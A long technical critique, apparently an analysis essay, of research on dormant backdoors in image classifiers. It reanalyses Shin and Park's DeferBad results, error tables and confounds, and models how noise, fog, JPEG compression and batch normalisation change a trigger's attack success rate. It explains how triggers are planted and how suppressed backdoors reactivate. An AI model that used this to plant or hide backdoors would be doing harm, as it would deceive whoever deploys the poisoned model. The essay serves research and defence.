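
The clean and corrupted results differ in both the fine-tuning images and the test images. A higher ASR could therefore mean that fine-tuning on corrupted images revived the suppressed backdoor more fully, or that a trigger works better on a corrupted test image. Readers would probably take a claim that backdoors withstand fog or compression to mean the second. Shin and Park suggest that the backdoor may draw on robustness properties of the model, but their results don't establish whether the rise comes from fine-tuning or testing.

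Several features of the results suggest that fine-tuning caused the rise. The ASR jumps even under the mildest corruption. For VGG16 with ISSBA, JPEG compression at quality 80 raised it from 48.5% to 98.0%, and the much heavier compression at quality 40 added only one more point. If damage to the test images were helping the trigger, more damage should help more, at least until the ASR neared 100%. Across all the comparisons, rises became less common as severity grew, from 26 of 35 at severity 1 to 23 at severity 3 and 17 at severity 5.

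The results for ResNet18 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet give a similar hint. After fine-tuning, the network was as accurate on mildly foggy images (59.6%) as on clean images in the clean condition (59.1%), so the fog no longer hindered recognition. Yet the ASR was 94.2%, compared with 32.7% in the clean condition. A change in the weights during fine-tuning explains this rise more easily than the mild fog itself does.

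#### Suppressed behaviour can return without corruption

Fine-tuning alone can bring back suppressed behaviour. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the influence of particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples was about 50% after unlearning, but returned to nearly 100% when the researchers fine-tuned the classifiers only on the other training examples. The experiment involved no triggers, so it doesn't show how far a backdoor will return, but it makes strong reactivation by unrelated images plausible.

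How strongly a backdoor returns also depends on details of the fine-tuning. In Shin and Park's tests on clean data, the ASR generally rose when they fine-tuned fewer layers. One exception was EfficientNet-B0 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, which had an ASR of 0.04% in the main experiment and about 30% when they fine-tuned every layer. With VGG16 and ISSBA, the combination that showed the most striking rise, fine-tuning more layers sometimes lowered the ASR to below 10%.

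That instability matters because each row of the tables has only one clean result. The six reliable values for VGG16 with ISSBA are all compared with the same 48.5%, so they are not six separate confirmations. If that clean run happened to revive the backdoor poorly, it would produce all six rises. The same goes for the 32.7% clean result for ResNet18 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. Both combinations with rises above 30 points started from a low clean result, as one would expect if an unlucky run were part of the explanation.

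Shin and Park don't report how much their results varied between repeated runs. Jin and colleagues ran related attacks with five random seeds, and their widest 95% confidence interval on Camelyon17 was about 18 points in either direction. Variation of that size wouldn't by itself explain a 50-point gap, though DeferBad's results could easily vary more than those of the attacks Jin and colleagues tested.

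#### The fine-tuning sets may differ in other ways

The clean and corrupted fine-tuning sets may differ in more than corruption. CIFAR-10-C consists of altered test images, whereas the clean condition used training images. Shin and Park don't say how many corrupted images they fine-tuned on, or how they kept them separate from the images they tested on. Their table of settings leaves the learning rate, number of epochs and optimiser to the user, so readers can't check that the two conditions involved the same amount of training.

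The Tiny ImageNet-C scores give a more specific reason for doubt, because three quite different corruptions lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Before fine-tuning, the suppressed ResNet18 with BadNets scored 59.0% on clean images. At severity 1 it scored 32.6% with JPEG, 33.4% with noise and 32.5% with fog, a drop of about 26 points each time. The other two networks show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the severity-1 scores of the corresponding ResNet18 ranged from 81% to 94%.

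The most likely explanation is that something common to the whole corrupted set, perhaps how its makers cropped or resized the pictures, disrupted the models more than the mild corruptions did. Fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet-C would then mostly have adapted the models to that difference, and the rise from 32.7% to above 94% might have little to do with fog, noise or JPEG. Fine-tuning on the same pictures without added corruption would test this.

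How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend heavily on how the data used to plant it relates to the fine-tuning data. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues included ordinary BadNets as a baseline and fine-tuned the backdoored models on Caltech101, a dataset of photographs of objects. The ASR fell from above 90% to 78.5% when they had planted the backdoor using other Caltech101 classes, and from above 90% to 4.5% when they had used ImageNet. On the other four datasets, the ASR of BadNets after fine-tuning was also lower with ImageNet, by between 19 and 58 points.

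Those backdoors were active from the start, so fine-tuning could only preserve or erase them. In DeferBad, fine-tuning also has to undo the suppression. A greater difference between the two datasets might therefore help DeferBad even though it hurts BadNets, so we can't infer the direction of the effect in one from the other. The comparison also changes the classes in the fine-tuning and test sets, so it isn't a clean test of distance between datasets. Still, ASR differed by 74 points with no common corruption involved.

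#### When did the trigger go on?

Shin and Park do not make clear whether they added the trigger before or after the corruption. It would have been simplest to add it to the ready-made CIFAR-10-C images, in which case the corruption would not have damaged the patch or the ISSBA pattern.

This would remove an apparent conflict with the pixel calculations, which suggested that JPEG should erase most of a faint, fine pattern. An ASR of 99% at quality 40 is surprising if the images were compressed after ISSBA's pattern was added, but not if they were compressed before. Similarly, under fog at severity 5, VGG16's ASR fell to 54.1% with the visible patch but reached 99.8% with the faint ISSBA pattern. Fog applied after the trigger would cut the contrast of both to about 40%, and there is no obvious reason for the faint one to do better.

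The order also affects the falls in attack success rate. For EfficientNet-B0 with BadNets, the rate dropped from 86.1% to 59.5% at JPEG quality 80, which barely damages a high-contrast patch even when compression comes after the trigger. Weaker reactivation therefore seems a better explanation than a damaged trigger. The backdoor apparently never reactivated in VGG16 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, where the rate was exactly zero in nine conditions, including mild ones.

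### The models before fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning the suppressed models, Shin and Park also tested them on corrupted images. The weights are the same throughout these tests, so the results isolate the effect of corrupting the test images.

On CIFAR-10, the highest ASR under any corruption before fine-tuning was 1.6%. For VGG16 with ISSBA at fog severity 5, ASR rose from 1.1% before fine-tuning to 99.8% afterwards. The high ASR therefore required fine-tuning, since corrupting the test images alone did not activate the backdoor.

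These columns can't show what corruption does to an active backdoor, though. The trigger almost never works on a suppressed model, so corruption has little attack success to reduce. The columns rule out only that corrupting the test images was enough by itself to cause the rise. Corruption could still help the trigger once fine-tuning has partly revived the backdoor.

On Tiny ImageNet, most of the values also stayed low, but some rose well above zero, especially under fog. The table gives the ASR before any fine-tuning, with accuracy on untriggered images in the last column.

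| Network and trigger | ASR, no corruption | Fog 1 | Fog 3 | Fog 5 | Accuracy at fog 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, BadNets | 0.5% | 11.5% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| ResNet18, ISSBA | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| VGG16, BadNets | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| VGG16, ISSBA | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 0.3% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
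| EfficientNet-B0, ISSBA | 0.3% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 18.2% | 5.9% |

For ResNet18 with BadNets, the rise from 0.5% to 21% is the closest the paper comes to evidence that corruption at test time can activate a suppressed backdoor. The missing control also matters most here, because the model misclassified 93% of ordinary images at fog severity 5. If it put many of them into the target class, 21% could occur without any trigger.

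EfficientNet-B0 gives some support to this interpretation, because its ASR was similar with two different triggers. ResNet18 is evidence against it, with an ASR of 21.0% for BadNets and only 1.1% for ISSBA. But the models were trained separately and may favour different classes when they can't recognise an image. Running the same foggy images through each model without the trigger would settle the question.

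### Errors in the published results

The paper contains several inconsistencies, and some of them affect the cases with the highest ASR:

- Shin and Park write that the ASR reached 99.76% under Gaussian noise. In their table, that number belongs to VGG16 with ISSBA under fog at severity 5.
- The Gaussian-noise results for VGG16 with ISSBA match those for ResNet18 with ISSBA in all twelve numbers, six before fine-tuning and six after. They probably belong to ResNet18. Accuracy after fine-tuning is 90.5%, 80.7% and 76.3%, close to ResNet18's results with BadNets, whereas VGG16 with BadNets scored 83.7%, 67.9% and 58.8%.
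- The main text gives EfficientNet-B0 an ASR of 97.35% with BadNets after clean fine-tuning. The table has 86.13%, and 97.35% is the value from before the suppression. For ISSBA the text gives 61.68%, which is the result for JPEG severity 1, where the table has 58.17%.
- The appendix contrasts an ASR above 95% for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, under several corruption types, with 32.70% on clean data. The 32.70% is for BadNets, which exceeded 95% only with JPEG. The values above 95% under fog and noise are for ISSBA, whose clean level was 82.16%.

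The accuracy and ASR may also be swapped in the table for ResNet18 with ISSBA at JPEG severity 5, which lists an accuracy of 70.1% and an ASR of 75.3% after fine-tuning. If these are correct, fine-tuning on compressed images lowered accuracy on compressed images by three points, although it raised ResNet18's accuracy in every other condition on CIFAR-10-C. If they are swapped, accuracy rose there too, and the ASR was 70.1%, still below the clean level.

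Despite these errors, the rise remains for VGG16 with ISSBA under JPEG and fog, and for ResNet18 with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. But the errors make the noise results for VGG16 with ISSBA unusable, and they are a reason to check the remaining numbers against the original output.

The preprint has two versions, one with four tests of detection and mitigation methods and the other with seven. Both contain the same corruption tables and all the errors listed above. In later work on related attacks, Jin and colleagues compared their method with four earlier attacks that rely on fine-tuning, but DeferBad was not one of them, and *Dormant Backdoor* did not include it as a baseline either.

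### The experiment that would settle it

Fine-tuning and testing each need a clean and a corrupted version, which gives four combinations. For VGG16 with ISSBA on CIFAR-10 and JPEG severity 1, Shin and Park supply two of the four, plus the results without fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning images | Clean test images | JPEG test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Clean | 48.5% | missing |
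| JPEG | missing | 98.0% |

Write $A_{ft}$ for the ASR, with $f$ for the fine-tuning images and $t$ for the test images, each 0 if clean and 1 if corrupted. The reported rise is $A_{11}-A_{00}$, and it splits into two parts:

$$A_{11}-A_{00}=\underbrace{(A_{10}-A_{00})}_{\text{change in fine-tuning}}+\underbrace{(A_{11}-A_{10})}_{\text{change in test images}}$$

The left bracket shows how much more strongly fine-tuning on corrupted images revives the backdoor, comparing two differently fine-tuned models on the same clean test images. The right bracket shows how corruption affects the trigger's success when one model is tested on both clean and corrupted images.

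The split can come out differently if the researcher changes the test images first, through $A_{01}$. The gap between the two routes is the interaction,

$$A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00},$$

which is large and positive if the backdoor works best when fine-tuning and test images match. With invented values for the missing cells, the main possibilities for VGG16 would look like this:

| Clean fine-tuning, JPEG test | JPEG fine-tuning, clean test | Likely explanation |
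| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 98% | JPEG fine-tuning revives the backdoor more fully |
| 97% | 50% | JPEG compression of the test image helps the trigger |
| 45% | 50% | The backdoor needs matching fine-tuning and test images |
| 97% | 98% | Either change is enough to raise the ASR |

Anyone who still has the fine-tuned models could fill in the missing cells without further training by running each model on the other set of test images. This would help, but it wouldn't resolve the reliance on a single clean baseline or the differences between the datasets.

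The clean and corrupted fine-tuning sets should contain the same pictures, and the learning rate, training time and choice of layers should be identical. Since CIFAR-10-C contains only test images, the experimenter would have to apply the corruption code to training images. She should repeat each fine-tuning run with several random seeds, starting from several independently backdoored models. If the clean ASR for VGG16 with ISSBA then averages 95% instead of 48.5%, the reported rise disappears.

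Each corrupted test should use both orders, with the trigger added before the corruption and after it. Each cell also needs the no-trigger target rate. The stricter count that Jin and colleagues use is a useful addition, and under corruption, with the trigger added first, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c(x_i))\neq t\ \text{ and }\ f(c(T(x_i)))=t\big].$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before, with $f$ the network and $t$ the target class. The formula counts an image only if the trigger moves it into the target class after the versions with and without the trigger have gone through the same corruption.

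Finally, the experiment should include a model whose backdoor has not been suppressed. Fine-tuning can't reactivate a backdoor that is already active, so if this model's ASR also rose after fine-tuning on corrupted images, reactivation couldn't be the full explanation. Its ASR would have to start well below 100% to leave room for a rise, which a lower poisoning rate could achieve.

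## Why corruption can raise attack success

Shin and Park's experiment leaves open whether corrupting a test image can raise the ASR, but in principle it can. The corruption may damage the picture more than the trigger, so that the trigger determines the model's prediction more often. It may push images towards the target class whether or not they carry a trigger. Or it may resemble the trigger closely enough to activate or strengthen the backdoor. Each effect would raise the ASR, so other measurements are needed to tell them apart.

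### Trigger evidence against picture evidence

Take a model with two classes, one of which is the target. A triggered image from the other class gives the network evidence for the target class (the trigger) and evidence against it (the rest of the picture). If random variation follows a bell curve, then

$$\text{ASR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{aT-cC+b}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. $T$ is the strength of the trigger evidence and $C$ the strength of the content evidence, while $a$ and $c$ are the fractions of each that survive the corruption. The bias towards the target class is $b$, and $s$ is the spread. Here $T$ and $c$ are plain numbers, not the trigger and corruption functions.

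Without the trigger, the $aT$ term disappears, which gives the no-trigger target rate. For images that belong to the target class, the content evidence changes sign, so accuracy on that class is $\Phi((cC+b)/s)$. The table uses $T=C=2$ and $s=1$. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real network.

| Situation | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ | ASR | No-trigger target rate | Accuracy on target class |
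| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No corruption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| Content suffers more | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 84% | 21% | 79% |
| Trigger suffers more | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 16% | 5% | 95% |
| Bias, nothing else left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Bias, everything intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 99.9% |

The ASR is 84% in three cases, each for a different reason. When only the bias is left, the trigger has no effect, which is clear from the no-trigger target rate. The other two cases are harder to tell apart. Subtracting the no-trigger rate from the ASR leaves 63 percentage points when corruption damages the content more than the trigger and 68 when it adds a bias toward the target class, compared with 48 without corruption. Yet the trigger is no stronger in either case, and in one it is a tenth weaker.

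Accuracy on the target class separates them. Losing content evidence makes the network worse at recognising both classes, whereas a bias makes it worse at one and better at the other. If $z(p)$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, the surviving trigger evidence and the bias follow directly from the measured rates:

$$\frac{aT}{s}=z(\text{ASR})-z(\text{no-trigger rate})$$

$$\frac{2b}{s}=z(\text{target-class accuracy})+z(\text{no-trigger rate})$$

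With ten classes this is only an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. But it requires only the model's predictions on triggered and untriggered images, sorted by class.

A wider spread can also raise the ASR. If $T$ is 1 instead of 2, the ASR without corruption is 16%, and doubling $s$ raises it to 31%. More randomness makes every answer less certain, including the correct one, so it can only move the ASR closer to 50% and can't explain a rise to 98%.

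If the attacker adds a patch after the corruption, $a$ stays at 1 and any loss of content favours the trigger. With $c=0.8$, the ASR rises from 50% to 66%, but this increase does not measure how robust the trigger is.

### Are backdoors robust shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label refers to. The white square in the corner of a dog photo labelled "airplane" fits this description. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) cites an argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is a strong spurious feature.

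A strong feature isn't necessarily robust, so corruption won't always hurt the trigger less than the picture. In the formula, strength is $T$ and robustness is $a$, and a network can respond very strongly to an intact trigger but barely at all to a slightly damaged one. JPEG compression nearly disabled the otherwise perfect noise trigger that Xue and colleagues tested, whereas sunglasses kept working as a trigger under heavy blur. The shortcut idea explains why networks learn triggers so readily, but not which corruptions those triggers will survive.

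Liu and colleagues speculate that the uneven responses they measured come from what they call dual-target training, in which the network minimises one loss on clean images and another on triggered ones. This is plausible because the triggered loss is normally computed only on images with intact triggers, so the network is not directly trained to handle damaged ones. The effect of blur or fog then depends on which details of the trigger the network happened to learn. This would explain why ASR varies so much between corruptions, but it gives no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

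Shin and Park only conjectured that robustness explains the higher attack success, and this explanation fits their most striking case poorly. Corruption can favour the trigger by damaging the image only if the network loses much of its evidence about the image's content. Yet after fine-tuning, their VGG16 model still classified most untriggered compressed images correctly.

Most other experiments had little chance of detecting this effect because their attacks succeed on nearly every clean image. With $T=6$ and $C=2$, the clean ASR is above 99.9%, so removing most of the content evidence would not visibly raise it. A useful test would start from a clean ASR of about 50%. The signal calculations suggest that noise may raise the ASR of a small high-contrast patch and that JPEG compression may lower the ASR of a faint, fine pattern.

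### Noise that leads to the target class

A network may also favour the target class when a corrupted image contains no trigger. The clearest early evidence comes from *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020). The paper adapts titration from chemistry by gradually adding Gaussian noise to images and observing the network's output.

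In an introductory example, Erichson and colleagues backdoored a four-class network with a 3×3 patch on 10% of the training images. They then added increasing noise to one untriggered image from each of the three non-target classes and averaged the network's outputs over 200 such series. The noise had little effect on the outputs of a network without a backdoor, but it moved the backdoored network's outputs for all three images towards the target class, which they call a "sink" for noisy images.

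Three images are a small sample, and the larger experiments used a slightly different measure. The team counted how often the network gave any class a probability above 95%. The next table shows the results for networks with a patch trigger when the inputs were pure noise instead of images. The team found nearly identical scores when it added noise to real images.

| Dataset and network | Noise level | Confident answers, no backdoor | Confident answers, backdoored models |
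| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

These percentages include confident answers for any class, so they aren't no-trigger target rates, although the small example suggests that the confident answer is usually the target. The researchers also chose each noise level because it separated the two kinds of model well, but the gaps are still very large. In PyramidNet, the score was 43.6% when the target was class 3 and 99.9% when it was class 28 or 53, so results for one target class may not apply to others.

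When Erichson and colleagues made the trigger fainter without changing the number of triggered training images, the attack abruptly stopped working below a certain intensity, and the confidence score dropped in a similar way. The mislabelled images were still in the training set, so wrong labels alone don't seem to be enough for noise to produce these confident answers. It seems the network has to learn the trigger first.

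The effect should be weak for mild noise. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the score of a class changes with pixel value $i$, small noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes that score by approximately

$$\Delta Z\approx\sigma\sum_i g_i\eta_i,$$

where each $\eta_i$ is a standard normal random number. The average change is zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Noise of this size makes the scores less certain but doesn't move them towards any class. Erichson and colleagues conclude that the sink is strictly a nonlinear effect, one that appears only when the noise is strong enough for this straight-line approximation to fail.

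The noise was very strong. Trigger intensities ranged from 0.5 to 2, which suggests pixel values of about that size. On that scale, a noise level of 10 would hide the picture completely and far exceeds anything in ImageNet-C.

#### Noise inside the network

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, found a similar collapse by adding Gaussian noise to the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They left the image and the weights unchanged. They ran each image through the network 1,000 times, or 100 times for ImageNet, and recorded how often each class scored highest.

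With mild noise, the answer still depended on the image. An unusual picture of a horse, for example, drifted towards "bird" or "airplane". With strong noise the image stopped mattering. Ren and colleagues prove why this happens in networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones alone. The final scores split into two parts:

$$\text{scores}=\sigma\,u+e(x,\sigma)$$

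The vector $u$ depends on the network and the random noise but not on the image $x$. The remainder $e$ stays within a fixed bound however large $\sigma$ becomes, so the term containing $u$ dominates as the noise grows, and the largest entry of $u$ determines the class.

Under strong noise, networks without a backdoor spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored convolutional networks assigned the vast majority of images to the target class. This held across five attacks, including BadNets and a blended trigger. The result doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that predictions stop depending on the image. Ren and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a backdoored network devotes a disproportionate share of its internal capacity to the target class.

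The experiment provides little direct evidence about grainy photographs, because cameras don't add noise to a network's activations. When Ren and colleagues instead added noise to the input images of ten backdoored CIFAR-100 models, the predictions did not concentrate on the target class. This result fits poorly with the sink that Erichson and colleagues reported.

Clipping may explain much of the conflict. Ren and colleagues clipped noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Erichson and colleagues apparently did not, because their noise levels from 10 to 100 would be nearly indistinguishable after clipping. A 3×3 patch that raises 27 colour values by 0.5 above mid-grey scores 27 × 0.5² = 6.75 on an ideal detector that looks for it in a fixed place. Unclipped noise with a standard deviation of 10 produces scores with a standard deviation of about 26, so around 40% of pure-noise images score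 higher than the patch. With clipping, noise can match the patch's score only by pushing all 27 values to 1, which even extreme noise would do in about one image in 134 million.

Real networks aren't ideal detectors, and 40% falls short of the near-total collapse in the titration experiments. But the clipped result applies better to photographs, because image files can't store pixel values far outside the normal range.

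Ren and colleagues also report that strong noise on the images tends to collapse the model's predictions onto one dominant class, which was not the backdoor's target. The ASR will rise sharply under noise if the experimenter happens to have picked the dominant class as the target, and fall otherwise. Repeating the experiment with every class as the target would remove this element of luck.

### When the corruption looks like the trigger

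Noise can itself be a trigger. In *NoiseAttack*, Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to respond to the strength of Gaussian noise. They labelled airplane images "bird" after adding noise of strength 5 and "cat" after adding noise of strength 10. They also added noise to images from the other classes but kept the correct labels, so that only noisy airplanes would activate the backdoor.

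On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 model gave the attacker's answer for 93% of noisy airplanes, averaged over the two targets. The most effective noise in testing often differed from the noise in training:

| Number of targets | Training noise | Most effective test noise | Average ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 97.2% |
| 2 | 5, 10 | 5, 13 | 93.2% |
| 3 | 5, 10, 12 | 3, 8, 13 | 91.5% |
| 4 | 5, 10, 12, 15 | 4, 8, 11, 13 | 77.2% |

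Here test-time noise directly improves a backdoor, though Miah and colleagues picked the test levels that gave the highest ASR, so part of the gain may be chance. The network may have learned boundaries between noise levels, which would explain the pattern. With a single target, it has to distinguish clean airplanes from airplanes with noise of strength 5, and noise of strength 7 is further from that boundary. With two targets, 13 is further than 10 from the "bird" level. With three, the middle target works best at 8, away from the neighbouring level of 12. The top level with four targets doesn't fit this explanation, because its best test noise is 13 rather than above 15.

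A corruption benchmark could easily activate such a backdoor. If the attack's noise strengths are grey levels out of 255, as its near-invisibility suggests, the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a strength of about 10, almost exactly the "cat" level. The match is imperfect because Miah and colleagues added the same noise to all three colour channels, while the benchmark adds separate noise to each. Even so, the backdoored model might well classify an ordinary noisy photograph of an airplane as "cat", although no attacker added the noise.

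Independent noises add by their squares, so a corruption can also push an existing trigger up the scale. Adding noise of 4.9 to a trigger of 5 gives

$$\sqrt{5^2+4.9^2}\approx7,$$

the most effective level for the single-target model. In the two-target model, adding the mildest benchmark noise to a "bird" trigger gives about 11.4, which is closer to the "cat" level. The corruption might therefore lower the ASR for one target and raise it for the other.

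For most triggers the resemblance is weaker, as between elastic transformation and WaNet's warp. A corruption that resembles the trigger raises the no-trigger target rate, but so does one that favours the target class for an unrelated reason. An experimenter can separate these causes by training a second model with the same target class and a different trigger. If the rise came from resemblance, it should disappear or move to another corruption in the second model.

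Erichson and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the network's scores when noise was present. In backdoored models, the pixels under the trigger patch stood out. This suggests that noise may push images into the target class partly by activating the network's trigger detector, even when the noise looks nothing like the patch to a person.

### A model with an exact solution

Seddik and Seddik analyse a backdoor simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. An attacker adds a fixed trigger to a fraction $\pi$ of the points in one class and relabels them as the other. The poisoning rate for the whole training set is $\pi/2$, because $\pi$ is a fraction of one class only.

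They compare two classifiers. A linear classifier adds up the input values with fixed weights. The other adds a squared term that can specialise in the trigger:

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c_0$$

The classifier chooses the target class when $f$ is negative. The vector $u$ is the trigger direction, adjusted for how the data vary, and the model learns $w$, $\beta$ and $c_0$ in training. Training on clean data gives $\beta = 0$. Poisoning makes $\beta$ negative, so a large component along $u$, whether positive or negative, counts as evidence for the target class.

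Let $S$ be the strength of the content and $A$ the size of the trigger, both in units of the random variation within a class. When the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and when the poisoned fraction is small and the trigger large, the ASR approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2}\right)$$

for the linear classifier and

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4+4}\right)$$

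for the one with the squared term. Both are contests between content, which contributes $-S$, and the trigger. The fourth power makes a strong trigger far more effective. To succeed with a hundredth of the poisoned data, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier but only about three times as strong against the other.

The theory closely fits Seddik and Seddik's experiments, but these are a less demanding test than they may appear. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they estimated the averages and variation of two image classes, then drew artificial points from matching normal distributions. They also trained neural networks with fixed and with adaptable features, and weaker triggers were enough to attack those with adaptable features.

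#### More noise at test time

The published formulas assume that test images vary exactly as much as training images. It is possible to relax this by keeping the trained weights fixed and multiplying the test noise by $k$. This extension isn't a result from the paper. The chance that an image ends up in the target class becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+k\,q\,z+\tfrac12\beta k^2z^2}{k\,r}\right)\right]$$

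where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $m$ is the classifier's score at the centre of the cluster. The score's slope along the trigger direction is $q$, and $r$ is its spread from noise in other directions at the training level. The table uses $S=1.5$ and $\pi=1\%$. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the no-trigger target rate.

| Test noise | Linear, $A=5$ | Squared term, $A=3$ | Squared term, $A=5$ |
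| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as training | 14% / 7% | 23% / 7% | 68% / 7% |
| 2 times | 30% / 23% | 38% / 26% | 61% / 27% |
| 5 times | 42% / 38% | 53% / 49% | 62% / 51% |
| 10 times | 46% / 44% | 63% / 62% | 67% / 64% |

For the linear classifier, extra noise moves both rates towards 50% but never past it. The squared term behaves like the sink because $z^2$ can't be negative, so noise in either direction pushes images towards the target class. Doubling the noise quadruples the average push, and with enough noise both rates approach 100%.

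With the weaker trigger, the ASR rises from 23% to 63% as noise increases, even though the trigger's own contribution shrinks from 16 percentage points to one. With the stronger trigger, the ASR is almost the same at ten times the initial noise level, but noisy images now go to the target class almost as often without the trigger. Someone who measured only the ASR would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had survived.

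#### Less contrast

The same squared term makes the trigger less effective when contrast falls. Suppose a corruption shrinks every image towards the average image, leaving 40% of the contrast, as the strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C does if we ignore its haze. The trigger, content and random variation shrink by the same factor, so the linear classifier's ASR only changes from 14% to 15%. With the squared term, the trigger evidence falls to roughly 0.4², or 16%, of its original strength, and the ASR for $A=5$ drops from 68% to about 26%.

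This conflicts with the idea that a learned trigger is generally more robust than the picture. It is also consistent with Li, Zhai and colleagues' finding that patch triggers are sensitive to lost contrast.

#### Triggers in quiet directions

The formula for $A$ divides the trigger's size by how much ordinary images vary in the same direction. Even a faint checkerboard therefore has a large $A$, because photographs seldom vary that way. The division implies that a trigger requires less of the attacker where the data vary little, although Seddik and Seddik write the opposite.

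Pixel noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, so its relative effect is largest in directions where images vary little. Suppose ordinary images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along the checkerboard direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is within the range of CIFAR-10-C, would raise that to about 0.051, a fivefold increase, while hardly affecting broad shapes. In the example with $A=3$, multiplying the noise in the trigger direction by five while leaving the content evidence unchanged raises the ASR from 23% to 46% and the no-trigger target rate from 7% to 38%.

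If real networks behave like this, the sink could appear under much milder noise than Erichson and colleagues used, and finely detailed triggers would be most likely to produce it. This prediction needs testing because a single squared term is much simpler than a deep network. An experimenter could train one set of models with a fine trigger and another with a broad one, add mild noise to untriggered images, and compare how many of those images each set assigns to the target class.

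## What model architecture explains

Shin and Park saw the largest rises and the largest falls in different networks, so the type of network might determine how a backdoor responds to corruption. They partly attribute the return of a hidden backdoor to batch normalisation, a layer that ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 contain and that Shin and Park treat VGG16 as lacking.

### How batch normalisation responds to corruption

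Batch normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. For each channel, meaning the output of one filter, it computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation and $\mu$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

During training, the layer takes $\mu$ and $v$ from the current batch of images. It also keeps a running average of each, for example

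$$v_{\text{stored}}\leftarrow(1-m)\,v_{\text{stored}}+m\,v_{\text{batch}},$$

and uses these stored values once training is over. A finished model therefore normalises foggy images with statistics from clear ones. If its owner fine-tunes it on foggy images, the layer re-estimates the statistics.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, and responds to the trigger with 3. A corruption halves all activations, so the response drops to 1.5, and the stored statistics leave it there. The variance of the halved activations is 0.25. Once the layer has re-estimated it, the output is

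$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{0.25}}=3,$$

the same as on a clean image. With the common setting $m=0.1$, and if the weights stay fixed, the response recovers to 2.1 after 10 batches and 2.9 after 40. Forty batches of 128 images are about one pass through 5,000 images, so even brief fine-tuning is enough.

But re-estimation also restores responses to image content. If the channel's response to a dog's ear fell from 2 to 1, it returns to 2. Re-estimation should therefore move both accuracy and the ASR back towards their clean levels, and it does not explain why the ASR would end up higher.

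Re-estimation could favour the trigger if the corruption changed some channels much more than others and did not affect the trigger. Suppose JPEG compression removes most fine detail from ordinary photographs, cutting the variance of a fine-detail channel from 1 to 0.04, and the attacker adds a fine trigger after compression. The trigger still produces a response of 3, which re-estimation increases to 15, while channels that respond to broad outlines hardly change. If noise instead raised the fine-detail channel's variance to 4, re-estimation would reduce a response of 3 to 1.5.

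The CIFAR-10 results only partly fit these predictions. As predicted, fine-tuning and testing on noisy images lowered the ASR of the BadNets patch in both networks with batch normalisation but not in VGG16. If Shin and Park added the trigger last, JPEG compression should have raised the ASR of the faint ISSBA pattern more in ResNet18 than in VGG16. Instead, the ASR fell in ResNet18 and doubled in VGG16.

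### The layer and the hiding procedure

The two large rises are also evidence against batch normalisation as the main cause. One was in ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation, and the other was in VGG16, whose original design predates it, so a large rise can apparently occur without the layer. This assumes that Shin and Park used a VGG16 without batch normalisation, though many later versions include it. Using the layer doesn't guarantee a rise either, since EfficientNet-B0 includes it and its ASR with BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell under every corruption.

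A comparison between the networks is hard to interpret anyway, because Shin and Park hid the backdoor differently in each kind:

| | ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | No |
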